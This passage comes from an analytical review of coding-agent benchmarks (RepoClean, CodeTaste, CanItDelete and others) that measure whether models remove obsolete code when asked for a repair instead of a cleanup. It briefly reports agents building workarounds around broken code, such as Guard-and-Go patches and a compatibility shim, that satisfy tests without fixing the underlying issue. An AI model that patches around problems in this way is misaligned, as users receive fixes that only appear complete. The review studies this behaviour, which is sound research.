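Each run had a 60-minute limit, which ended about a third of the 1,201 unsuccessful runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B failed more often by running out of time than by submitting a wrong patch. The evaluator scored the edits made before the limit, so these models' coverage partly depends on speed and may understate what they could delete with more time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always submitted a patch before the limit.

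### The same tasks with a repair request

The researchers ran the paired experiment on GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They replaced the cleanup instruction with a general repair request, which begins with the statement that the repository is not working correctly and asks the agent to fix it. The table compares coverage under the two instructions on the same 40 tasks. The gap is in percentage points, and the ratio is coverage under the repair request divided by coverage under the cleanup instruction.

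| Model | Coverage, cleanup | Coverage, repair | Gap | Ratio | Recovery, cleanup | Recovery, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 32 | 54% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 37 | 47% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 28 | 44% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

With the repair request, the models deleted roughly half as much obsolete code but repaired about as many of the failing test files. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired slightly more.

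GPT-6.1 Sol removed over two thirds of the old code when asked to delete it, even without being told which files it was in, but little more than a third of the same code when asked for a repair. This is good evidence that inability to delete doesn't fully explain why the model leaves old code behind. Lack of time is also an unlikely reason, because the model rarely reached the time limit on the full benchmark.

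Inability still explains much of the old code that the models left in place. GPT-6.1 Sol left 62.8% of it when given the repair request and 30.5%, about half as much, when told to clean up. Qwen3.8-27B left 78.2% and 50.0%, nearly two thirds as much. An instruction to clean up would therefore help the weaker model less, unless that model also got better at finding and removing the code. The explicit scores are also lower bounds on ability, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rose when the researchers told it which files to look in.

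These comparisons use totals, and a model may not have deleted the same lines under both instructions. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the published averages are consistent with the model deleting unprompted anywhere from 10% to 54% of the code it deleted on request. The actual share is probably near the top of that range, since some old code is easier to find than the rest, but only a line-by-line comparison of the patches could confirm this.

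Forty tasks is a small sample, though the gaps are large. A rough calculation that assumes independent tasks and the widest possible spread between them gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 62 points for GPT-6.1 Sol's gap. The interval for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also above zero, while the interval for Qwen3.8-27B just includes zero. The real intervals are probably much narrower, and all three gaps are in the same direction.

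The number of resolved tasks is much less informative. It stayed at 6 of 40 for GPT-6.1 Sol and fell from 8 to 4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 4 to 2 for Qwen3.8-27B. Even if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost four tasks and gained none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

### How tests recover while old code stays

In 87 of the 200 tasks, the old code makes every hidden test file fail. A single error that stops the program from loading can cause this, and fixing it may restore many test files at once. The agent could fix it by deleting one line or adding a definition like "is_py3 = True", and leave hundreds of other old lines in place.

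Some of those other lines may no longer run, like Jedi's helper function once nothing calls it. Others may run without affecting any result that a test checks. A model can also work around the harmful lines, as in the Guard-and-Go patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Coverage counts every line equally, so the same score could come from workarounds or from unused functions left in place. Which is more common matters, because a workaround may fail on inputs that no test covers, while leaving an unused function alone is a reasonable response to a request for a repair.

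The researchers could separate harmful lines from harmless ones by restoring one piece of old code at a time and checking whether any test fails. The count of harmful lines would be rough, because some pieces might cause failures only in combination. They could then report coverage for each group separately.

An invented example shows how much this could change the interpretation. Suppose 55% of the old lines are harmful and the rest are harmless. The model deletes 70% of each kind when told to clean up, but 60% of the harmful lines and 10% of the harmless ones when asked for a repair.

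```
cleanup = 0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 70% = 70%
repair  = 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 10% = 37.5%
```

These totals are close to GPT-6.1 Sol's real scores. But 27 of the 32.5 points in the gap come from harmless code, which the model had little reason to touch. If nearly all the old code were harmful, the same totals would mean the model had worked around much of it.

### Comparing the two prompts

The two prompts differ in much more than whether they ask for deletion.

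| Part of the prompt | Cleanup instruction | Repair request |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | "remnants of obsolete implementations from an older version have been reintroduced" | "This repository is not working correctly" |
| How far it extends | Perhaps many files, functions and classes | Nothing |
| What to look for | Five kinds of obsolete code, including unused functions and old code that still runs | Nothing |
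| The goal | Identify and remove the obsolete code, so that the program behaves like the current version | Investigate what is going wrong and fix it |
| How to fix it | Build on the current code and avoid redesigning or replacing it | Make whatever source-code changes the fix needs |
| Related leftovers | Remove imports, variables and helpers that go with the old code | Nothing |
| Limits | Preserve code unrelated to the obsolete parts and avoid unrelated changes | "Focus on the issues you identify and avoid unrelated edits" |

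Both prompts also instruct the agent to write clear code in the project's existing style, not to break things that work, and to remove its temporary files when it finishes.

Both prompts forbid unrelated changes. Jedi's unused helper is obsolete, so deleting it is part of the job under the cleanup instruction but arguably an unrelated edit under the repair request. A model that follows both instructions perfectly could therefore delete all the old code in the cleanup session and only the harmful code in the repair session. This would produce a large gap in deletions even if the model had no reluctance to delete.

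In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) provide evidence that a short clause asking for restraint can change how models edit. They planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. One version of the request added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Nothing else changed, so that clause's effect is much easier to isolate than the effect of any clause in *RepoClean*.

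Excess change is how much of the function a model changed beyond what the known fix required. On average it fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, where 0.1 is roughly a tenth of the function. It fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of functions that models fixed rose by 2.3 percentage points.

If the repair request's clause about unrelated edits also reduced deletion by a third, GPT-6.1 Sol's coverage would have been about 55% without the clause, rather than 37%. The clause would then account for 18 of the 32 points in GPT-6.1 Sol's gap. The same calculation gives 16 of 37 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 11 of 28 for Qwen3.8-27B.

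These figures show that the effect could be large, but they are not estimates of its size. Asking a model to keep the original code discourages deletion more directly than asking it to avoid unrelated edits. Zhu and colleagues studied functions of about ten lines, and much of the excess was new code. The cleanup instruction also has a clause about unrelated changes, so only the difference between the two clauses can contribute to the gap.

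### What the extra information could explain

An agent given the cleanup instruction also knows that the problem comes from old code somebody put back, so it can suspect that an unfamiliar function is part of that code. An agent that knows only that the program is broken may see an undefined variable, conclude that somebody forgot to define it, and add the definition.

Yuan and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of information separately. When they added the commit message and any discussion, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 removed exactly the same logging as the developer in 42.4% of tasks, up from 26.1%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 35.9% to 49.9%. Every prompt in these logging tasks told the agent to remove something, so the gains must come from knowing more about the change. These figures ignore edits to other code, so they are higher than the agreement rates given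 earlier.

General guidance on how and why logging is commonly removed helped much less, raising the same score by 1.0 point for Claude Code and 0.3 points for OpenHands. This suggests that the cleanup instruction's list of five kinds of obsolete code contributes less than its statement that old code is back. But the list may matter more than the logging guidance did, because it makes harmless leftovers part of the task.

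A commit message can come close to specifying which code to remove, while the cleanup instruction is the same for every project. The gains from context in the logging study may therefore be larger than those from the diagnosis in *RepoClean*.

The models found and fixed roughly as many failures without the diagnosis, even though the repair request does not describe a symptom. Recovery fell by only 6.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Qwen3.8-27B, and it rose by 4.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Trouble finding what was broken is therefore probably not the explanation. The diagnosis may instead have affected whether the models recognised the cause as obsolete code and kept looking for more of it.

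The rule against redesigning or replacing existing code could also raise coverage by discouraging workarounds. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a method in the Jedi task despite the rule, and no experiment has tested the rule separately.

The remaining difference is the request to remove code, which both permits deletion and makes it the goal. This difference is closest to what researchers mean by a disposition to delete, but its share of the gap is unknown. Subtracting the other effects wouldn't isolate it, because the clauses interact. Once the prompt identifies old code as the cause of the failure, removing that code no longer seems like an unrelated edit. A clause that forbids unrelated edits might therefore have a large effect without that diagnosis and almost none with it.

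### How far the result extends

The researchers kept only tasks in which the old code breaks tests, which gives an agent asked for a repair a reason to investigate at least some of that code. In a working project, an agent would have less reason to look, so it would probably delete less unprompted than the 22% to 37% in this experiment. However, the repair request includes a clause calling for restraint, which many real requests lack. Without it, the models might delete more.

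The size of each task may also affect the gap between the two instructions. Few bug fixes leave hundreds of obsolete lines across a project, and an agent that has fixed one visible error is likely to stop before it finds them all. The gap could be much smaller with only one or two old lines next to the bug, like the shop's rounding rule. All the projects are in Python, where a reference to a missing variable often goes unnoticed until the line runs. Many other languages report such errors before the program starts, which would make some of the old code easier to find.

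The experiment also has no control for unrequested additions, so the gap could reflect a general habit of doing only what the user asked. Zhu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this habit fully explains it. They had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 working repairs from five models that had the most excess, and 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks that the fix did not require. Models therefore do some unrequested work when it involves adding code. But these were the most extreme cases, on different code, so they do not show that models are more willing to add than to delete.

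There is also no human baseline. A programmer given the repair request would probably also leave some unused functions in place. In the Lego experiment, people who weren't reminded that removing pieces was free removed the brick about two thirds as often as those who were. The models' ratios of 44% to 54% are lower, but the cleanup instruction is far stronger than that reminder.

Testing two more versions of the repair request would make the result much easier to interpret. One would leave out the clause about unrelated edits. The other would keep it and add a sentence allowing the agent to remove code that is no longer needed, without saying that any exists. For three models and 40 tasks, this would take 240 more runs of at most an hour each. If permission alone brought coverage close to the cleanup score, that would indicate that the models could find the old code without a diagnosis and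 had left it because they treated it as outside the job.

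## Specified refactorings versus a named area to improve

A repair request gives a model a clear goal, which is to make a broken program work again. When the request is to improve code that already works, the model has to choose what to improve. If it leaves duplicated or obsolete code in place, it may have avoided deleting that code, or it may have improved something else instead.

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 refactorings that developers made in open-source projects. Agents attempt each refactoring from two descriptions, one detailed and one that names only the area to improve.

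To find large refactorings, the researchers looked for commits that changed at least 45 files and had words such as "deduplicate" or "reorganize" in their messages. They rejected commits whose messages contained "fix", then used language models to score how likely each remaining commit was to be a refactoring. On average, the developers' patches in the final set changed 92 files, removed 1,415 lines and added 1,190.

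Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the detailed descriptions, which average 1,921 characters and explain what to change and why. A language model then shortened each one to a focus area of about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming". The researchers read all the short versions to make sure that none revealed the refactoring. The agents had no access to the project's history or the internet, so they could not look up the refactoring.

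### Scoring by patterns

Two programmers can carry out the same refactoring with different names and layouts, so Thillen and colleagues score patterns of code instead of exact lines. A removal rule describes a pattern that the old program contains and the developer's version does not, such as calls to a retired helper function. An addition rule describes a pattern that appears only in the developer's version. The average task has 63 removal rules and 18 addition rules.

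An edit meets a removal rule only if no matches remain in the program, and it meets an addition rule if the new pattern appears at least once.

```
alignment = rules met / all rules    if the tests still pass
alignment = 0                        if they do not
```

Suppose the shop's program adds 20% tax by writing "price * 1.2" in three files, and the developer replaces all three with a shared function. There are three removal rules, one for the old calculation in each file, and one addition rule for a call to a tax function. The agent sees only "Improve price calculations". The edits below are invented.

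| Edit | Removal rules met | Addition rules met | Tests | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a shared function in all three files | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | Pass | 100% |
| Uses it in two files and leaves the third alone | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | Pass | 75% |
| Writes "price * TAX_RATE" in all three files | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Pass | 75% |
| Deletes an unused discount function | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Pass | 0% |
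| Uses a shared function everywhere but gets the rate wrong | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | Fail | 0% |

The third edit meets every removal rule but leaves the same sum in three places. The fourth edit is a good deletion that fits the request, but it scores zero.

### The drop in alignment

| Model | Detailed description | Focus area only | Focus area, plan first | Focus area, best-matching plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
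| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.2 could clearly do most of this work when given the detailed description. It met 89% of the rules and kept the tests passing in 76 of 100 tasks, even though an $11 spending limit stopped it early in 14 of them. The next three models met 63% to 70% of the rules but broke the tests in more than half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to replace text across whole projects with a single command, while GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits. Qwen3's explicit score is so low that we can infer little about its disposition from its open score.

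On the short requests, GPT-5.2 kept the tests passing in 87 tasks, more than before, but met only 10.6% of the rules, so broken tests do not explain its low score.

### Reluctance to delete, or a different improvement

If a model were specifically reluctant to delete code, the short request should cause a larger drop in the removal rules it meets than in the addition rules.

| Model | Removal rules, detailed | Removal rules, focus area | Addition rules, detailed | Addition rules, focus area |
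|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 89.6% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 69.0% | 9.7% | 75.6% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6% | 12.1% | 79.0% | 10.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 58.9% | 11.5% | 75.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 30.6% | 6.7% | 56.6% | 4.4% |

When the prompt named only a focus area instead of specifying the refactorings, the share of removal rules GPT-5.2 met fell by 78 percentage points, and the share of addition rules fell by 80. For the other four models, the addition share fell by 9 to 28 points more than the removal share. The relative drop was also larger for addition, as the models met 12% to 22% as many removal rules as they had with specified refactorings, and 8% to 14% as many addition rules.

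The addition rules serve as a rough control for the removal rules, but the two sets are not independent. Both describe the same refactoring, so an agent that chooses a different one will miss nearly all of both, however willing it is to delete. The similar falls therefore suggest that the choice of refactoring matters a great deal, but they could hide a reluctance to delete that shows only when the agent chooses the same refactoring as the developer.

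An agent reluctant to delete code would add the new pattern but keep the old code beside it, meeting addition rules and missing removal rules. With the short requests, all five models did slightly better on removal rules, although the differences are within the margin of error. With the detailed descriptions, they did better on addition rules, by 26 points in Qwen3's case. Those descriptions told them what to replace, so the leftover code looks more like unfinished work than reluctance. The scoring also contributes to this gap, because one leftover match fails a removal rule while one new match satisfies an addition rule.

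The number of lines the agents removed and added is a separate check, because it does not depend on what the developer chose. The counts are averages per task and exclude comments, documentation and settings.

| | Removed, detailed | Added, detailed | Removed, focus area | Added, focus area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,005 | 974 | 328 | 304 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 536 | 510 | 190 | 141 |
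| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 511 | 1,011 | 467 | 462 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 461 | 540 | 167 | 127 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 346 | 785 | 1,233 | 102 |

The developers removed 1,023 lines and added 931. An altered line counts as both a removal and an addition, so similar numbers mostly reflect rewriting. But with the short requests, each of the five models removed at least as many lines as it added, and removals rose relative to additions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the average program 500 lines longer when it followed the detailed description and 5 lines shorter when it chose its own improvement.

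GPT-5.2 removed only a third as many lines with the short request, but it also added only a third as many. Much of Qwen3's deletion was probably excessive, since only about a tenth of the lines it removed matched a removal rule and it broke the tests in 42 tasks. The excess may have come from a handful of tasks where it removed a huge number of lines.

The tables are much more consistent with models choosing a different, usually smaller, improvement than with models being unwilling to delete code. The drop is steeper than in *RepoClean*, where models removed roughly half as much obsolete code when given a repair request. A phrase like "Refactor routing system" has dozens of correct answers, unlike *RepoClean*'s tasks, which each have one.

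### What the agents did instead

Thillen and colleagues examined four tasks in detail for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, including "Refactor routing system", which comes from Bytebase, a database tool with a web interface. The developers had standardised the names of the interface's page addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead reorganised the routing code on the server, and GPT-5.2 deleted an old method and its data type from the interface's router. Both scored 0%, although GPT-5.2 had made the kind of unrequested deletion this comparison is about.

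Some short requests almost specify the refactoring. For gqlgen, a Go library, the request was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase". Go had recently introduced a shorter name for one very common type, and the developers had switched to it everywhere. GPT-5.2 made the same switch in 231 files and met every rule, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 93.3% of the rules.

The example from Amazon's command-line tool counts against my reading of the tables—or rather, against any reading that leaves reluctance out altogether.

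The developers had replaced a third-party testing package with one built into Python, which meant changing the imports in 178 test files. When asked to "Update test mocking dependencies", GPT-5.2 changed none of them and instead added a small file that makes the old imports work. This edit is close to Guard-and-Go and met 3.1% of the rules. In Mockito, a Java testing library, GPT-5.2 corrected misspelled class names but kept the old names as wrappers. So agents sometimes keep old code and build around it when the request is open, even if this is not the main reason for the low scores.

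### Planning before editing

In the plan-first mode, the agent receives the same short request, explores the project and writes a concrete plan, which a fresh session then carries out. On the Amazon task, GPT-5.2 replaced the imports properly in this mode and met 60.9% of the rules, so its earlier failure was not due to inability.

Across all 100 tasks, planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's alignment, to 15.1%, and the tests passed just as often. GPT-5.2 removed 953 lines per task with planning, up from 328 and close to the developers' 1,023, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to delete. But most of the code it removed was different from what the developers removed. It met only 17.2% of the removal rules, up from 10.3%, and the share of its removed lines that matched a removal rule stayed at 27%.

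Planning helped the other models less. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained a few points of alignment but broke the tests more often, Qwen3 barely changed, and MiniMax M2.7 got worse. With 100 tasks and margins of error of around four or five points, these smaller changes may be noise.

In the last mode, the agent proposes five different plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with access to the detailed description, picks the plan closest to the developer's refactoring, and a fresh session carries it out. Because the judge uses that description to choose, the score measures whether the agent's plans included the developer's idea, not what the agent would do unprompted.

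When GPT-5.2 was given only an area to improve, its alignment reached 20.6% and it met about a quarter of the rules. It met 89% when it had the full description, so poor execution is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from having five plans. To check whether the judge was choosing badly, the researchers added the agent's original single plan as a sixth option. The share of rules that the chosen plans would meet then rose from 17.3% to an estimated 21.7%, about what the single plans had achieved. The judge seems to have chosen sensibly from five weaker plans. An agent told to produce five distinct ideas may well avoid the obvious one, which is sometimes the one the developer had.

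### Naming the type of change

*An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a model's refactoring depends on knowing what to look for. It tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now several generations out of date, on 180 small refactorings from Java projects. The researchers took each developer's finished file and undid only the refactoring by hand, so any other change that had made the refactoring worthwhile was already in place.

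The refactorings fall into three groups, which are extracting, inlining and renaming. Extracting moves code into a new variable, function or class, often to replace several copies. Inlining does the reverse, replacing uses of a variable or function with its contents and deleting the original. The table shows how many of the developers' refactorings GPT-4 found.

| Request | All (180) | Extracting (60) | Inlining (40) | Renaming (80) |
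|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for anything to refactor | 28 (16%) | 14 (23%) | 6 (15%) | 8 (10%) |
| Look for this type of refactoring | 94 (52%) | 28 (47%) | 12 (30%) | 54 (68%) |
| The same, with the usual reason for it and an example | 120 (67%) | 37 (62%) | 19 (48%) | 64 (80%) |
| The same, showing only the relevant part of the file | 156 (87%) | 49 (82%) | 34 (85%) | 73 (91%) |

Gemini found 7 of the 180 with the general request and 38 when told the type.

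Inlining is the closest of the three to a deletion task. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 which variable or function to inline, experienced developers rated 35 of its 40 results at least as good as the original developer's. When the prompt named the type of refactoring but not the location, GPT-4 found 12 of the 40 opportunities. Both prompts gave it permission and a goal, so the difference comes mainly from finding the opportunity. With the general request it found 6, but it may have detected other inlining opportunities and suggested different refactorings instead.

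Among the extractions, GPT-4 was somewhat better at removing duplicated code than at splitting large classes and functions. In a sample of 112 changes that the models made under the general request, which didn't mention duplication, 35 extracted code to reduce it and only 4 inlined code.

### Naming the place

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) also vary the instruction in *SmellBench*, but their variations don't separate capability from disposition. They had an agent plant seven kinds of design flaw, including dead code, in seven working Python projects, producing 294 tasks. The "guided" instruction names the flaw and the file, and the "targeted" instruction also names the class or function.

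Both instructions tell the agent what to remove, so comparing them only measures the benefit of knowing where it is, which was moderate. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, agents worked on the right class or function 88% of the time with the targeted instruction and 67% with the guided one. A language model's rating of the result rose less, from 0.44 out of 1 with the guided instruction to 0.50 with the targeted one, and it fell slightly on the hardest tasks. Lin and colleagues do not report dead code separately for the two instructions.

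Agents that had to find the flaw themselves did not consistently use more computation. They quickly settled on a plausible spot and started editing. This may still be relevant to unprompted deletion, because an agent given only a focus area could easily do the same and fix the first misspelled class name it finds.

### A goal instead of a procedure

Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refactoring with LLMs* that a vaguer instruction can produce better code, although so far it has always looked like a disadvantage. For the 61 refactorings in a well-known catalogue, they gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 either the catalogue's step-by-step procedure or just the general goal of making the code more readable and easier to maintain.

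On the catalogue's short examples, GPT-4o-mini performed the intended refactoring in 84% of cases when given the steps and 30% when given only the goal. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 100% and 36%. The researchers then measured the results on 53 examples from real Java projects. Complexity here is the number of separate routes through the code, so a lower number means simpler code.

| Version | Complexity, GPT-4o-mini | Lines, GPT-4o-mini | Complexity, DeepSeek-V3 | Lines, DeepSeek-V3 |
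|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step procedure | 6.01 | 27.4 | 6.25 | 32.0 |
| Goal only | 5.83 | 31.4 | 6.05 | 28.0 |

The developers' own versions averaged 5.82 and 23.7 lines. The advantage of the goal-only instruction is about 0.2 on a measure that varies by more than 5 from one example to the next, and the line counts differ in opposite directions for the two models. Some of the specified refactorings also add structure, so a model that follows the steps can produce longer code. I think this is weak evidence that goals produce better code.

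 The result does show that a model can miss the intended refactoring without leaving the code any worse.

"Remove dead code" is one of the 61 refactorings, and both models carried it out under every instruction, including the one that gave only the goal. The catalogue has a single short snippet for it, so the dead code was probably easy to spot, but these two fairly weak models still removed it when the instruction didn't mention removal.

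### One developer's choice as the answer key

*CodeTaste*'s 7.9% measures agreement with one developer, and it understates how much sound cleanup an agent does unprompted. The developers knew their projects' plans and had usually lived with the problem for some time. An agent told only to "Improve internal organization and naming" cannot know that the developer wanted five new packages. A second developer given the same instruction might not have guessed it either, and Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how high a realistic score would be.

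The rules make the measure stricter still. On the Amazon task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the 178 test files but met only 15.6% of the rules, partly because it missed some files and partly because it imported the new package directly, whereas the developers had used their own module to import it. The researchers call this penalty "a bit harsh". They tried to filter out addition rules that enforce arbitrary choices by using a language model, but when a human expert checked 30 rules, 5 of the 19 that the filter had kept still looked too restrictive.

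The test requirement can also penalise good deletions. An edit has to leave at least as many tests passing as the lowest count from several test runs on the old program and the developer's version. An agent that removes an unused feature along with its tests could fall below that number and score zero.

These results don't show whether the unmatched deletions were good. Somebody would have to inspect them, as Liu and colleagues did with a sample of 112 changes. They judged 86 (77%) to be beneficial, although with the same general request GPT-4 had found only 16% of the developers' refactorings and Gemini only 4%. Nobody has yet done the same for the 953 lines per task that GPT-5.2 removed after planning.

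## What narrows the gap: hints, exact lines and training

Researchers can find out why a model leaves code in place by supplying what it might lack, one thing at a time, and seeing which changes the result. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this on CanItDelete, where the whole task is to delete code from one file. Every version of their prompt asks for deletion, so the results are better evidence about why models get requested deletions wrong than about why they don't delete code unprompted.

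### Four requests for one deletion

They ran five models under four conditions, each adding to the guidance in the one before. The requests below are invented examples for the shop that wants to stop giving loyalty points on refunds and exchanges.

| Condition | Request | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | "Remove loyalty points from refunds and exchanges." | Which lines to delete |
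| Ban on workarounds | Adds "Remove the code completely. Do not disable it, comment it out or put it behind a condition." | Which lines to delete |
| Region named | Adds "The code is in 'refund' and 'exchange'." | Which lines in those functions to delete |
| Exact lines | Adds "Delete lines 7 and 11. Keep everything else." | Nothing, apart from making the edit |

The next table gives the success rates. Each model has 200 tasks except Claude Opus 4.8, which has 173 because technical failures at the provider left the other 27 without a usable answer in every condition.

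| Model | Ordinary request | Ban on workarounds | Region named | Exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

Compared with the ordinary request, the ban changed success by −2.5 to +2.5 points. Naming the region added 0 to 7 points, and giving the exact lines added 6.5 to 31.5.

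Few of the failures probably come from models interpreting "remove" loosely, as if switching a feature off were enough. If many did, the ban should have helped, but across the five models successes went from 601 to 599 out of 973, and incomplete deletions from 220 to 221.

This null result is little evidence about open requests, because the ordinary CanItDelete request already specifies what to delete and the ban only spells out the same goal. A bug report may not mention deletion at all, so an added sentence could have a large effect there. In *RepoClean*, three models deleted about twice as much old code when prompted for cleanup as when prompted for a repair.

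A single clause can also change behaviour if the original request left the choice open. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause about keeping the original code, GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting made about half as much excess change (0.159, down from 0.299). Claude Opus 4.7's edits were already small and barely changed. To learn how a ban affects unprompted deletion, researchers would have to add it to a bug report, perhaps in the 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks that have deletion-sensitive checks.

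Naming the region helped GLM-5.2 most, which solved 14 more tasks than with the ordinary request. No other model gained more than seven. Finding the right function within a file therefore seems to be a small part of the problem for most of these models, although a function can be long and contain several pieces to delete.

Specifying the exact lines to delete helped every model. Incomplete deletions fell from 220 to 54, and 35 of those 54 were Qwen3-235B's. But this condition also told the models to keep all other text, and because the lines came from the developer's patch, it removed any doubt about what the developer wanted deleted. Such doubt is less likely, though, because Ebrahimi and colleagues had checked that a reader could work out every boundary from the request and the file.

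As practical help, exact lines are of little use. Once somebody knows them, a short program can delete them without a language model.

### Why exact lines are not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 39 of the 200 tasks (19.5%) when given the exact lines to delete. In six, it left some of the target in place. In the other 33, it removed the whole target but also made an unwanted change, such as deleting past the marked lines or adding code. It made 32 such edits under the ordinary request, so the line numbers and the instruction to keep everything else did not reduce them.

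Some of the extra deletions may be sensible, but they still break an explicit instruction. It would help to know whether the model makes extra deletions on the same tasks in each condition. If it does, something about those files probably causes them. If the tasks differ, the model can probably make most of the edits correctly, but not consistently.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that models lack control rather than capability. Yet they also describe finding the exact code and leaving the rest alone as "distinct capabilities", which seems more accurate. All four conditions clearly ask for a deletion, so a model that tries but misses a line or removes one too many has failed at something it was asked to do.

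Their conclusion fits Claude Opus 4.8 best, because that model can make nearly all of these deletions once it knows which lines to remove, although identifying the lines is also a skill. The conclusion fits Qwen3-235B worst, because that model fails 43.5% of the tasks even when given the exact lines.

Engineers already train models to stay within a boundary. *AiXapply* (2026), which trains small models to merge an edit into a complete file, uses this reward when the result differs from the correct one:

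```
reward = max(0, 1 − α × wrong lines inside the target region
                  − β × unintended changes outside it)
```

The values of α and β set the penalties for leaving a line inside the region and for deleting past the region's edge.

### Naming the files in a whole project

Finding the old code matters more when it is spread over a project. The average task in *RepoClean* has old code in about 16 files. *RepoClean* repeated 40 tasks with the cleanup instruction plus a list of those files, without saying what was obsolete in them.

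| Model | Coverage, no list | Coverage, with list | Recovery, no list | Recovery, with list | Resolved, no list | Resolved, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 84.6% | 66.5% | 70.2% | 6 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 77.1% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 8 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 47.1% | 58.4% | 44.9% | 4 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the list cut the share of old code left in place from 30.5% to 15.4%, so not knowing which files to open was evidently a large part of its difficulty. The rise in resolved tasks is weaker evidence. Even if the model still resolved every task it had resolved without the list, the split would be five gained to zero lost, which would occur by chance one time in sixteen.

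The list did not help Qwen3.8-27B, which repaired fewer of the failing tests with it. A task's recovery score drops to zero if the edit breaks any test file that passed before, so the model may have damaged more working code. With only 40 tasks, some of the drop could also be due to chance.

These hints raise the explicit score, so they do not narrow the explicit–unprompted gap. If GPT-6.1 Sol's unprompted score stayed at 37.2%, its gap would grow from 32 points to 47. *RepoClean* did not test the list with the repair request. That test would show how much more old code a model removes when it is told where to look but not told to clean up.

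In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) added information to an open request. They asked an agent to make 24,620 short programs easier to maintain, once using only its own judgement and once with a tool that lists design flaws, their locations and a score for the whole file. The model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the five models in CodeTaste. With the tool, the share of edits that raised the score and kept the tests passing rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the programming language. The agent also did more restructuring and less cosmetic work.

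This agrees with the evidence from CodeTaste that models given an open request often lack a definite target. But the agent could check its work against the same score the researchers used to judge it, and they did not separate the value of the list from the value of having any feedback. The tool also led the agent to break more programs on the worst code. The score can improve without the agent deleting anything.

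### Asking for good code over many tasks

A general request for quality is easier to write than a list of flaws. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a request maintains code quality as a program grows. Agents built 36 programs over a total of 196 steps. At each step, an agent received a new specification and the code from the previous step, with no memory of writing it.

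The researchers tracked two signs of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions:

```
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Complexity is the number of separate routes through the code. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 100 lines, and ten functions that each have complexity 2 and 9 lines. The large function has a mass of 120 and the ten small ones have a combined mass of 60, so erosion is 120/180, or 67%.

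The basic prompt contained only an instruction to meet the specification. An "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, including needless checks and trivial wrappers. A "plan-first" prompt instructed the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor it. The figures are averages over all steps.

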